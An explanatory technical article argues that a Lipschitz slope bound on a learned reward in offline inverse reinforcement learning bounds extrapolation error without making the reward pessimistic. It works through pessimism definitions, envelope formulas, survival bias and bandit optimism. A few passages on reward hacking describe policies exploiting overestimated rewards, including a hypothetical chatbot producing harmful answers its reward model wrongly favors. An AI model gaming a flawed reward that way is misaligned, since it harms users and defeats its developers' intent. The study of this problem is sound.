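# Why a smoothness bound on a learned reward does not make it pessimistic away from the data

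## Learned rewards, fixed data and slope bounds

A learned reward function is a scoring rule that a computer fits to examples of good behavior. It gives each action in a situation a number, with higher numbers for better actions. A second round of training then adjusts a program's behavior to make its total score as high as possible. Because the examples come from a finite set of recordings, the function must also score situations that no recording contains, and those scores can be badly wrong. One common precaution, called a Lipschitz constraint, is to limit how steeply the function can change from one input to the next. This limit does not guarantee that unfamiliar situations get low scores.

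### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program is in a *state* s. For a robot arm that wipes a table, the state might be a camera image plus the angles of the joints. The program then takes an *action* a, such as a set of motor commands. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to every state and action, and the *return* adds up these numbers over a run, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

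return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return.

The reward in chess is easy to specify (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a formula like that for a clean table. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead infers the reward from demonstrations, the recorded states and actions of an expert. It looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behavior optimal or close to it. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert supplies routes through a city, and the algorithm has to recover what makes a route good. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published real-world application is Google's, which fitted a route-preference function with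 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

A learned reward can rank actions even in states where there is no expert action to copy, which is its advantage over the simpler approach of copying the expert directly. Rawat and Rust give sensible behavior outside the limited demonstrations as one reason for inferring a reward. Scoring unfamiliar states is therefore a large part of a learned reward's purpose.

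The demonstrations do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. For any function h of the state, adding γ·h(next state) − h(current state) to the true reward at each step leaves the best policy unchanged, because over a long run the additions cancel except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state. A learned reward can therefore fit the expert's behavior perfectly and still differ from the true one, even in states that the expert visited many times.

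### When no new experience can correct the reward

In many inverse reinforcement learning methods, the policy acts in the world or in a simulator, and the states it reaches are used in the next round of reward training. If a mistakenly high reward has led the policy to unusual states, that round can lower the reward there.

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines offline inverse reinforcement learning as learning from a static dataset, without interacting with the environment or receiving a reward signal. The restriction makes sense in healthcare or driving, where old records are plentiful and trial and error can hurt people.

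Yue and colleagues call the main difficulty *reward extrapolation error*, meaning that the learned reward fails to explain the task in states that the data do not cover and misguides the policy there. They attribute it to the demonstrations' partial coverage and to the flexibility of the networks that represent the reward. A large neural network can match a set of recorded points and take almost any values elsewhere. The lack of a reward signal and the ambiguity described above make the problem worse, since many candidate rewards can agree perfectly with the expert.

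Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset does include rewards, has a similar problem with its estimates of long-run value. The usual response is conservatism. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as treating uncertainty about actions outside the dataset pessimistically, so that the policy stays safe where the data are thin. For a learned reward, pessimism means roughly that an uncertain input gets a score no higher than its true worth.

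### Why a few wrong scores can matter so much

Reward errors in states far from the data can be harmful even when the reward is accurate on nearly all of the data and a few bad scores elsewhere barely affect the average.

Policy training searches for high-scoring states rather than sampling states at random. Suppose the reward function for the table-wiping arm scores some unrecorded posture too low. The policy will avoid that posture and at worst miss a useful move. If the score is too high, training will steer the policy toward the posture. Training therefore amplifies overestimates but not underestimates, and nothing prevents overestimates off-support (outside the region of states and actions that the data cover).

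*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports this effect in a learned value function, which estimates the whole future return instead of the immediate reward. The same mechanism applies to learned rewards. The average size of the actions in the dataset was around 0.6 to 0.8, but the actions that maximized the learned function almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range, well away from the data. Layer normalization, a standard technique that rescales a network's internal signals, did not change this.

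*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, treats the same problem mathematically. Lukas (2025), summarizing the paper, uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for a reward model that has low error on its training distribution but whose optimal policy does badly. *Regret* here is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible return, scaled from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst).

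The paper shows that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the training distribution gives every state-action pair some probability. The permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest pair. Even in the most favorable case, where a million state-action pairs are covered as evenly as possible, the paper's formula requires an average error below about 7 hundred-millionths of the reward's range to guarantee regret below 0.1. A fixed set of demonstrations usually gives many pairs no probability, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

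The companion result is negative. For any tolerance on the average error, if a bad policy visits only state-action pairs whose combined probability in the data is below that tolerance, then some reward model within the tolerance makes that policy optimal. To construct one, it is enough to set the reward high on the pairs the bad policy visits and leave it unchanged elsewhere, since those pairs are so rare in the data that the average error barely changes. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to favor refusals of dangerous requests. Harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space will be very rare in the training data. The reward model could mistakenly score them highly while barely increasing the training error, and a policy that maximizes the reward could then produce them.

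This worst-case analysis proves that a bad reward model exists, but not that training is likely to find it. Lukas points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The definition of safety also covers every possible reward function, including ones that jump from low to high between two nearly identical inputs. If such jumps are the problem, one could forbid them by bounding the function's slope.

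### The slope bound

A slope bound does this with a single number L. Write x and y for two inputs to the reward, each a state together with an action, and d(x, y) for the distance between them. The reward obeys the bound if, for every pair of inputs,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y).

The rewards of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Suppose L is 2, a demonstrated input x has a reward of 5, and an unfamiliar input y is at distance 3 from x. The two rewards can then differ by at most 6, so r(y) is between −1 and 11.

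Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, draw the condition as a curve held between two straight lines with slopes L and −L. Their definition allows any measure of distance, and the choice matters a lot when the inputs are images. With ordinary straight-line distance, the condition can also be stated in terms of the gradient, the list of rates at which the reward changes as each input coordinate changes. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state that for differentiable functions the bound holds exactly when the length of the gradient never exceeds L.

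The two usual ways to bound the slope of a neural network are the gradient penalty and spectral normalization. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) proposed the gradient penalty, a term in the training loss that increases when the length of the network's input gradient departs from a target at sampled points. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This limits the slope of the whole network.

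Both techniques began in image generation and then moved to learned rewards. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) found that their imitation method did not perform well without a slope constraint on the reward. Gradient penalties are still in use. *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, applies one to the network that supplies part of the robot's reward.

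In *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) train an evaluator on a fixed record of advertising auctions, then use it to improve a program that plans bids. They show that a plan's true quality obeys a slope bound, and they train the evaluator toward the same bound, partly to prevent "drastic value fluctuations" outside the data. Their guarantee limits the absolute gap between the evaluator's predicted score and the plan's true performance. This limit loosens as new plans move away from the recorded ones, and Mou and colleagues add two further constraints on the planner to keep its plans close. The slope bound does not determine whether the evaluator's scores are too high or too low.

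### Two other things called smoothness

People often call a function that obeys a slope bound "smooth", but the word has at least two other technical uses in related work.

In optimization, a function is *L-smooth*, or Lipschitz-smooth, if its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. A Lipschitz function has a limit on how fast its values change. *DC-LA* (2026), a paper on sampling algorithms, defines both properties. Neither implies the other. The function x² has a slope of 2x, which grows without limit, so x² is not Lipschitz on the whole line. But its slope changes at a constant rate of 2, so it is 2-smooth. The function |x| is Lipschitz because its values never change faster than 1 per unit of distance, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so it is not L-smooth for any L.

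The other use concerns *flatness in the parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A network sits in a flat region if small changes to these numbers barely affect its performance. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues steer the training of language models toward such regions. Like the gradient penalty above, their method penalizes a gradient, but this one measures how the expected reward changes with the *policy's* parameters, and the method leaves the reward function unchanged. They argue that policies which exploit errors in a reward often sit on sharp peaks of that reward, and in their experiments the method did better than the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also say they have not shown whether it avoids "flat but incorrect regions" of the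 reward.

For extrapolation, a smooth reward is one whose slope with respect to its *inputs* is bounded. This bound rules out the sudden jump in the worst-case construction, but the reward can still climb gradually to the same height over a long enough distance. In the numerical example, rewards of 11 and −1 at the unfamiliar input both satisfy the inequality, because the absolute value discards the sign of the change. The claim to test is that a slope bound limits how fast a learned reward can change between the demonstrations and an unfamiliar state, but does not determine whether it rises or falls.

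## What pessimism requires of a reward

A slope bound does not determine whether a reward rises or falls with distance from the demonstrations. Pessimism is supposed to determine that, but the word can mean at least three different conditions. In what follows, r is the true reward and r̂ is the learned one.

- *Pointwise pessimism*: r̂(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) for every state and action.
- *Ranking pessimism*: r̂ gives every off-support input a lower score than every demonstrated input.
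- *Value pessimism*: for every policy, the expected return computed with r̂ is at most the expected return computed with r.

All three conditions are one-sided, and swapping the two sides of any of them gives optimism instead. A slope bound stays the same when x and y are swapped, because |r(x) − r(y)| equals |r(y) − r(x)|.

Pointwise pessimism implies value pessimism, because a return is a sum of rewards with positive weights, so if no reward is too high, no return can be too high. The converse is false. For example, suppose a two-step run has a true reward of 3 at each step, with no discounting. Adding h(next state) − h(current state) to each reward, where h is 2 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the end, changes the rewards to 6 and −2 and lowers the return from 6 to 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general rule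 that an addition of this kind lowers every policy's return by the average of h over the starting states. The changed reward is therefore value-pessimistic, even though it is twice the true reward at the first step.

Ranking pessimism is independent of pointwise and value pessimism. Suppose a demonstrated input has a true reward of 5 and an unfamiliar one has 4, but their learned rewards are 2 and 3. Both learned rewards are too low, so pointwise and value pessimism hold, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward will choose the unfamiliar input. Conversely, adding 100 to a correctly ranked reward keeps the ranking but can make both lower bounds fail.

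In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) needed separate theorems to show that their estimated values are lower bounds and that unfamiliar states rank lower on average. Their method lowers estimated values at unfamiliar states and raises them at states in the data. The weight on this adjustment has to stay below a limit, relative to another penalty in the method, for the lower bound to hold, but it has to be large enough for the ranking to hold. The lower bound also assumes exact knowledge of the rewards and of how the environment responds to actions. Li and colleagues concede that without this knowledge they cannot bound the error outside the data.

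### What each condition buys

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, call pointwise pessimism "monotonicity" and show how it protects a policy trained on a learned reward. Suppose the best policy has a true return of 100 and a learned return of 97, and training finds a policy whose learned return is within 1 of the highest possible, so at least 96. Since learned returns never exceed true ones, this policy's true return is also at least 96, at most 4 below the best.

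The argument does not require the learned reward to be accurate on the policy that training finds. This matters because that policy may go where there are no data. Without the lower bound, training would have chosen a policy with a true return of 20 and a learned return of 130.

The argument uses monotonicity only to compare the final policy's two returns, so value pessimism would be enough, although Zhao and colleagues describe monotonicity as necessary for the guarantee. The argument also needs the 97, because a useful lower bound has to be close to the truth along at least one good policy. A reward of −1,000 everywhere is pointwise pessimistic for any ordinary task, but it gives no basis for choosing between policies.

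Ranking pessimism, by contrast, gives a policy a reason to stay near the data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention the simplest case, a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. No run can total more than 0, and a run reaches 0 only by using the expert's actions throughout, so the expert's policy is optimal. This protection weakens when demonstrated steps have different scores. For example, three demonstrated steps worth 1 each total 3, while an unfamiliar step worth 0.5 that leads to two demonstrated steps worth 10 each gives a total of 20.5.

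### The formal case for a lower bound

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, work with datasets that do include rewards. They split a policy's shortfall from the best possible return into parts. For a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, the split gives

shortfall ≤ (overestimate of the chosen policy) + (underestimate of the best policy).

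The overestimate is harder to control. The same dataset produces both the errors and the choice of policy, so the chosen policy favors actions that happen to be overestimated. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. If the choice did not depend on the data, errors that average to zero would tend to cancel.

A one-step task illustrates the problem. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 observations of an action whose true average reward is 0.5, and one observation each of 100 other actions whose true average reward is 0. Each observation includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 single observations will typically be about 2.5, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward will typically choose one whose true average is 0.

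Their remedy is to subtract a number Γ from each estimate, chosen for each state and action so that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its Γ. In the example, setting Γ to 3.5 divided by the square root of the number of observations bounds all the errors about 95 percent of the time. Γ is then 3.5 for the rare actions and 0.035 for the common one. The rare action with the highest estimate now scores about −1 and the common one about 0.465, so the policy correctly chooses the common one.

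For tasks with many steps, the algorithm does this at every step, working backward from the last. Jin and colleagues prove that the shortfall is then at most twice the expected sum of the Γ values along the *best* policy's path. Here the limit is 0.07. The bound holds however little data there is on bad actions, so it suits learning from an expert, whose recordings cover good behavior and not much else.

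Γ itself is a two-sided bound, since it limits the size of an error and not its direction. The estimate becomes pessimistic only when the algorithm subtracts it. (Subtracting an amount that grows with distance can turn a slope bound into a lower bound in the same way.)

The same reasoning applies to reward models trained on human preferences. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also finds the learned policy's overestimate hard to control, because the reward and the policy both depend on the dataset, so it uses a reward that is a lower bound with high probability. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still describes pessimism as "a central principle" of offline reinforcement learning.

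### Why optimism can correct itself online

Jin and colleagues subtract Γ from the estimate as a penalty. They point out that many online algorithms add it instead, as a bonus that encourages the program to explore.

In the same example, the luckiest rare action would then score about 6, and the program would try it. After 100 tries, its average is close to 0 and its bonus has shrunk to 0.35. The common action scores 0.535, so the program stops choosing the rare one. The mistake used up 100 tries, but those tries also gave the program the data that corrected it. An underestimate is not corrected this way online, because the program avoids the action and never learns that it was good.

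Offline, the number of observations stays at one however long training continues, so overestimates are never corrected. They carry over into the final policy. Underestimates also go uncorrected, but they do less harm because they only make the policy miss a useful action.

### Below which true reward?

The dataset in Jin and colleagues' setting records rewards, so "the true reward" has definite values there, but demonstrations do not record rewards. If every run has the same length, r and r + 100 make the same policies optimal and explain the same demonstrations equally well. Where r is 0, a learned score of 50 is 50 too high if the true reward is r and 50 too low if it is r + 100. Pointwise and value pessimism are therefore undefined until someone specifies which reward is the true one. Adding a constant does not affect ranking pessimism, but the additions built from h can also reverse rankings.

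Zhao and colleagues deal with this by writing out the whole family of rewards that make the expert optimal. Each member comes from a choice of two functions, V and A:

r(s, a) = V(s) − (expected V of the next state) − A(s, a) if a is not an expert action.

For expert actions the last term drops out. V is the value of being in a state, which may depend on the number of steps left, and A is the loss from departing from the expert. With V = 0 and A = 1, the formula gives Lazzati and colleagues' reward of 0 for expert actions and −1 for others. If V is instead the number of steps left, with A still 1, expert actions get 1 and others get 0. A learned score of 0.5 for an expert action is optimistic relative to the first reward and pessimistic relative to the second. Zhao and colleagues compare a learned reward only with the true reward built from the same V and A, and prove the inequality for each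 such pair.

A similar gap appears when the data consist of people's choices between two runs. The choices show how the rewards of the two runs differ, but not the reward of either run alone. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by measuring a policy's return relative to that of a fixed reference policy, which cancels any constant added to every run's reward. It then uses the least favorable reward model that still fits the choices.

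Lazzati and colleagues avoid comparing reward levels by having their algorithm output two sets of rewards. With high probability, the smaller set contains only rewards that explain the expert, and the larger set contains every such reward.

The simplest convention for a single learned reward is to fix its value at a demonstrated input and judge only how the reward changes from that value. This works as long as all runs have the same length.

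### A constant that changes no slope

Many tasks end early when the program succeeds or fails. A constant is then no longer harmless, because longer runs collect it more often.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, the method Blondé and colleagues study, has this problem. It trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to output a number D between 0 and 1 that is high when a state and action look like the expert's and low when they look like the program's. Two common ways to turn D into a reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that such methods also implicitly give the program a reward of 0 forever once a run has ended.

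Their example has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal that ends the run. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ to the goal. A competing policy goes back from s₂ to s₁ once before it finishes. The table gives the positive reward for each step, in natural logarithms, and the same reward minus 1.2. The discount factor is 0.99.

| | D | −log(1 − D) | Same, minus 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ (demonstrated) | 1/2 | 0.69 | −0.51 |
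| s₂ to goal (demonstrated) | 2/3 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| s₂ back to s₁ (never demonstrated) | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| **Return of the expert's route** | | 1.78 | −0.61 |
| **Return with one loop** | | 2.44 | −2.29 |

With the positive reward, the loop earns more than the expert's route, an effect called *survival bias*. With these rewards held fixed, looping forever would earn 34.8. Subtracting 1.2 from every reward removes the bias but leaves the difference between any two inputs unchanged, so any slope bound that held before still holds. Ranking pessimism also holds in both columns, because the undemonstrated step has the lowest score in each.

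The same subtraction can produce a bad policy in a different task. Imagine an expert who keeps a robot upright for 100 steps at a reward of 0.69 each, while falling over at once earns 0 and ends the run. Without discounting, staying up is worth 69 and falling 0. After the subtraction, staying up is worth about −51 and falling −1.2, so the learned reward favors falling. The reward is now lower at every input, which makes it more pessimistic in the pointwise sense, but it drives the policy away from the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee still holds but is useless here, because the learned reward underestimates the value of the best policy, staying up, by an extra 120.

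This happens because nothing was subtracted from the reward in the state after the episode ends. If that state also lost 1.2 at every step forever, every policy's discounted return would fall by the same amount and the agent's choices would not change. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore mark that state with an extra input and let the discriminator score it like any other, so that the method learns from the demonstrations whether ending is good or bad.

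Both biases show up in experiments. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), programs with positive rewards failed to learn any of the tasks, and their runs always lasted until the time limit. Negative rewards did better where completing the task was the only way to end a run. In the GoToDoor task, which can end in several ways, they gave shorter runs but also a lower success rate. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls this opposite problem *penalty bias*.

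Blondé and colleagues compared the positive reward with the sum of the two forms, which can take either sign. The positive reward did far better on simulated robots, where a run usually ends when the robot fails. Its advantage was smaller on the one robot whose run cannot end early. Kostrikov and colleagues report that the preference built into a reward's sign may give good results even with no expert data. Good performance on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward captures much about the expert.

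### A multiplication that lowers only positive rewards

Blondé and colleagues also propose *Pessimistic Reward Preconditioning Enforcing Lipschitzness* (PURPLE), which multiplies the learned reward by a factor κ that is above 0 and at most 1. This changes the reward's slope bound from L to κL.

Suppose κ = 0.5, so PURPLE halves each score and a slope bound of 2 becomes 1. A demonstrated input's score drops from 4 to 2, and an unfamiliar input's from 1 to 0.5. But another unfamiliar input's score rises from −6 to −3. If −6 was its true reward, PURPLE has turned a correct score into an overestimate. Blondé and colleagues state that positive rewards fall and negative ones rise. They mostly use −log(1 − D), which is always positive, so every score falls, whereas every score would rise with log D, which is always negative.

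If κ is the same everywhere, the multiplication also doesn't change which policy is best, since it scales every return by the same number. Blondé and colleagues compare the equivalent change in image generation to a lower learning rate.

Blondé and colleagues then consider a κ that stays near 1 where the input satisfies a chosen constraint and falls toward 0 where the violation is large, so that the reward there approaches 0. They describe this as punishing the policy for violations, which is right for positive rewards, but with log D it can do the reverse. A demonstrated input with D = 0.5 and no violation keeps its reward of −0.69. An unfamiliar input with D = 0.01 starts at −4.61, and a κ of 0.1 raises it to −0.46, above the demonstrated input. A varying κ also no longer guarantees a smaller slope, because the changes in κ contribute to the slope of the reward. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge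 that their robustness guarantees do not cover a κ that depends on the current state and action.

PURPLE shrinks rewards toward zero, but zero has no special status among the rewards that fit a set of demonstrations. Lowering scores regardless of sign requires shrinking them toward a floor m at or below all of them, replacing r with m + κ(r − m). With m = −6 and κ = 0.5, the scores 4, 1 and −6 become −1, −2.5 and −6. No score rises, and the slope bound drops from 2 to 1, just as it did when PURPLE raised −6 to −3.

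## What a slope bound permits outside the data

Suppose each input is a single number x, the reward is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, and the slope bound is L = 2. The input x = 3 is at distance 2 from the nearer data point, so its reward can differ from 2 by at most 4. It can be anything from −2 to 6. (The data point at x = 0 allows −5 to 7, which rules out nothing more.)

A straight line through the two data points has a slope of 1 and gives a reward of 4 at x = 3. But the true reward might peak at x = 1 and then fall at the same rate, reaching 0 at x = 3. Both functions fit the data and satisfy the bound. If the second is the true reward, a policy that maximizes the straight line will go to x = 3 and receive 0 instead of the predicted 4.

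The general argument has four steps:

1. If a reward obeys a slope bound, so does its negative.
2. The rewards that fit the data and obey the bound fill a band between a lowest and a highest function.
3. The highest function satisfies the bound just as well as the lowest.
4. Guaranteed pessimism requires the lowest function, so something other than the bound has to select it.

The example takes the rewards at the data points as given. Demonstrations do not record them, which makes the band wider still.

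### Turning a reward upside down

Changing the sign of a reward turns every rise into a fall of the same size. The slope bound limits only the size of a change, so −r satisfies it whenever r does.

Suppose a reward r satisfies the slope bound and has the same value c at every demonstration, as in Lazzati and colleagues' example, where all expert actions get 0. Then 2c − r also equals c at every demonstration and satisfies the same bound, but it rises wherever r falls. So for every permitted reward that decreases away from the data, there is another that increases by the same amount, and the bound alone gives no reason to favor the first.

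In the running example, the two demonstrated rewards differ, so the mirror image of the whole function does not match one of them. But to the right of x = 1, the straight line and the true reward are still mirror images around a reward of 2. At x = 3, the line gives 4 and the true reward is 0.

Guarantees built on slope bounds have the same symmetry. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the absolute difference between a policy's returns on a training task and on an unfamiliar task, one missing from the training data. The difference is at most a slope times the distance between the tasks, so the return on the unfamiliar task can be higher or lower. Asadi and colleagues prove a bound on how far an inaccurate model of the environment can shift a policy's estimated value. They derive it for errors in one direction, and the other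 direction follows because distance is symmetric.

### The highest and lowest permitted rewards

For a general dataset, write y₁, y₂, … for the rewards at the data points x₁, x₂, …, and assume that these rewards obey the bound among themselves. Comparing a new input x with the data point xᵢ gives

yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ) ≤ r(x) ≤ yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ).

The reward at x has to satisfy this for every data point at once, so it lies between two envelopes:

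lower(x) = the largest of the values yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ)

upper(x) = the smallest of the values yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ)

Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney found these formulas independently in 1934. *McShane-Whitney Extensions in Constructive Analysis* (Petrakis, 2018) proves that both envelopes fit the data and obey the bound everywhere.

*It fits the data.* At a data point xⱼ, the formula takes the smallest of the values yᵢ + L·d(xⱼ, xᵢ). The value for i = j is yⱼ, because the distance from xⱼ to itself is 0. No other value is below yⱼ, because the data obey the bound. The formula therefore gives yⱼ.

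*It obeys the bound.* Take any two inputs x and z. Going from x to xᵢ directly is never longer than going through z, so d(x, xᵢ) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, xᵢ). Multiplying by L and adding yᵢ gives

yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ) ≤ L·d(x, z) + yᵢ + L·d(z, xᵢ).

The left side is at least upper(x). If we choose the data point that gives the smallest value at z, the last two terms on the right equal upper(z), so upper(x) ≤ upper(z) + L·d(x, z). Swapping x and z gives upper(z) ≤ upper(x) + L·d(x, z), and the two inequalities together are the slope bound.

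The lower envelope also obeys the slope bound, and this needs no separate proof. Petrakis shows that negating the data, taking the upper envelope and negating the result gives the lower envelope, and negation preserves the slope bound.

Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) point out in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* that any weighted average of the two envelopes also fits the data and obeys the bound. Shifting the weight from one envelope to the other gives every value in the band between them. In the running example, beyond x = 1, the straight line is the average with three quarters of the weight on the upper envelope, and the true reward is the average with one quarter on it.

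| x | Lower envelope | True reward | Straight line | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (data) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 1 (data) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | −6 | −2 | 6 | 10 |

Sanjuan and colleagues also show that the band's width is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest data point. In this example, the width is 8 at x = 3 and 16 at x = 5. Even between the two data points, the upper envelope rises to 2.5, above both demonstrated rewards.

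The proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In *Dreaming Machine Learning*, Calabuig, Falciani and Sánchez-Pérez (2019) warn that the formulas may fail for a measure of distance that breaks this rule. Squared difference is one such measure. Suppose L = 1 and the reward is 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2. The squared difference between these inputs is 4, so the data obey the bound. But at x = 1, the first data point requires a reward of at most 1 and the second requires at least 3, so no reward fits.

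### Why pessimism needs the bottom of the band

Both envelopes satisfy the bound, so anyone who uses these formulas has to choose between them. Calabuig and colleagues extend a reward function for stock trading to new market situations. They use the lower envelope and note that some of their results also hold for the upper one. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, average out the noise in their data and then take the midpoint of the two envelopes.

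The midpoint is a sensible choice when errors in both directions are equally bad. If the data are exact, its error is at most half the width of the band. But it is not pessimistic. In the example it equals 2 everywhere beyond x = 1, so the input x = 3 scores as high as the best demonstration, although its true reward is 0.

If we know only that the true reward fits the data and obeys the slope bound, it could be the lower envelope. No permitted reward is below that envelope at any input, so the lower envelope is the only permitted reward guaranteed to be pointwise pessimistic, meaning that it never exceeds the true reward. Any other permitted reward is too high at some input if the true reward is the lower envelope.

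Petrakis proves that the lower envelope never exceeds the highest reward in the data. In the example, a policy that maximizes the lower envelope chooses the demonstrated input x = 1, while one that maximizes the upper envelope moves as far from the data as it can. The lower envelope can still be higher at an unfamiliar input than at a demonstrated one. At x = 1.2 it is 1.6, while the demonstrated reward at x = 0 is 1.

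Outside the data, a trained network's reward can fall anywhere in the band that the slope bound allows, depending on how the network was built and trained, unless something else lowers it, such as a penalty that grows with distance from the data.

### How the error adds up over a run

Suppose a policy starts at x = 0 and moves by up to 1 at each of ten steps, collecting the reward at every input it visits, including the first. If the learned reward is the straight line, the best plan is to keep moving right rather than stop at x = 1.

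| | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right to x = 10 | 66 | −24 |
| Stop at x = 1 | 21 | 21 |

The learned reward overestimates the walk's total reward by 90. It is accurate at both data points and between them, and its slope is only half the bound. The error at each step is twice the distance walked past x = 1, so the total error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It would be 380 after 20 steps.

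The total grows more slowly if the policy cannot keep moving away from the data. If every input it can reach is within distance D of the data, the learned and true rewards differ by at most 2LD at each step. With a discount factor γ, the returns then differ by at most 2LD/(1 − γ). For L = 2, D = 2 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 800.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020) prove a bound of the same form for long-run values in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*. Their data include rewards, and they put the slope bound on the function that estimates the whole future return. They compute the highest and lowest returns that a policy could have, given the data. The gap between the two is at most 2L/(1 − γ) times the largest distance from any input to its nearest data point. They report both ends because a single estimate can be dangerously wrong in medicine or finance. Someone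 who saw only the upper end would not know how low the return could be.

Distance can also grow because of errors in predicting the next state. Some offline methods, including the one by Yue and colleagues, train the policy inside a learned model of the environment. Asadi and colleagues show that if each one-step prediction is off by at most Δ, then after n steps the prediction is off by at most

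Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where K is a slope bound on how the next state depends on the current one. With Δ = 0.01 and K = 1, the predicted state can be off by 1 after 100 steps. At L = 2, this could change the reward at that step by 2, even if the reward function itself were perfect. With K = 1.1 the limit on the state error is more than 1,000, which is no useful limit at all.

### The same assumption, used optimistically

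Some algorithms for *bandit problems* deliberately maximize the upper envelope. In these problems, a program repeatedly picks one of many options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it picked. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) gives the example of choosing among thousands of banner ads to get as many clicks as possible on a website. Testing each ad separately would take too long, so the method relies on the assumption that similar ads get similar click rates. Formally, the average payoffs of two arms differ by at most the distance between them, which is a slope bound with L = 1.

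Their method, the *zooming algorithm*, first appeared in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008). It keeps a set of active arms and gives each one a confidence radius, which limits (with high probability) how far the arm's observed average is from its true average. The radius shrinks as the program plays the arm more often. In each round, the program plays the active arm with the highest index:

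index = observed average + 2 × confidence radius

One radius covers the noise in the observations. The other covers nearby arms, since the slope bound means that an arm within one radius of this one can be better by at most one radius. The index is therefore an upper bound on the payoff of every arm in that neighborhood, much like the upper envelope but with an allowance for noise.

This optimism corrects itself, as the exploration bonus does in online reinforcement learning. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, with high probability, the true average of any arm is below the best by at most three times the arm's current radius. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an arm's true average is 0.5 below the best, this bound and their formula for the radius limit the program to fewer than 6,000 plays of that arm in a phase of about a million rounds.

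Without noise, the connection is exact. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, a 1972 method for finding the maximum of an unknown function, always tries the input where the upper envelope is highest. In the running example, with x limited to the range from 0 to 3, it would first try x = 3, where the envelope is highest, at 6. It would observe a reward of 0, and the envelope's peak would drop to 3, at x = 1.5. Trying that input would give a reward of 1.5 and lower the peak to 2.5, which is still above the true maximum of 2.

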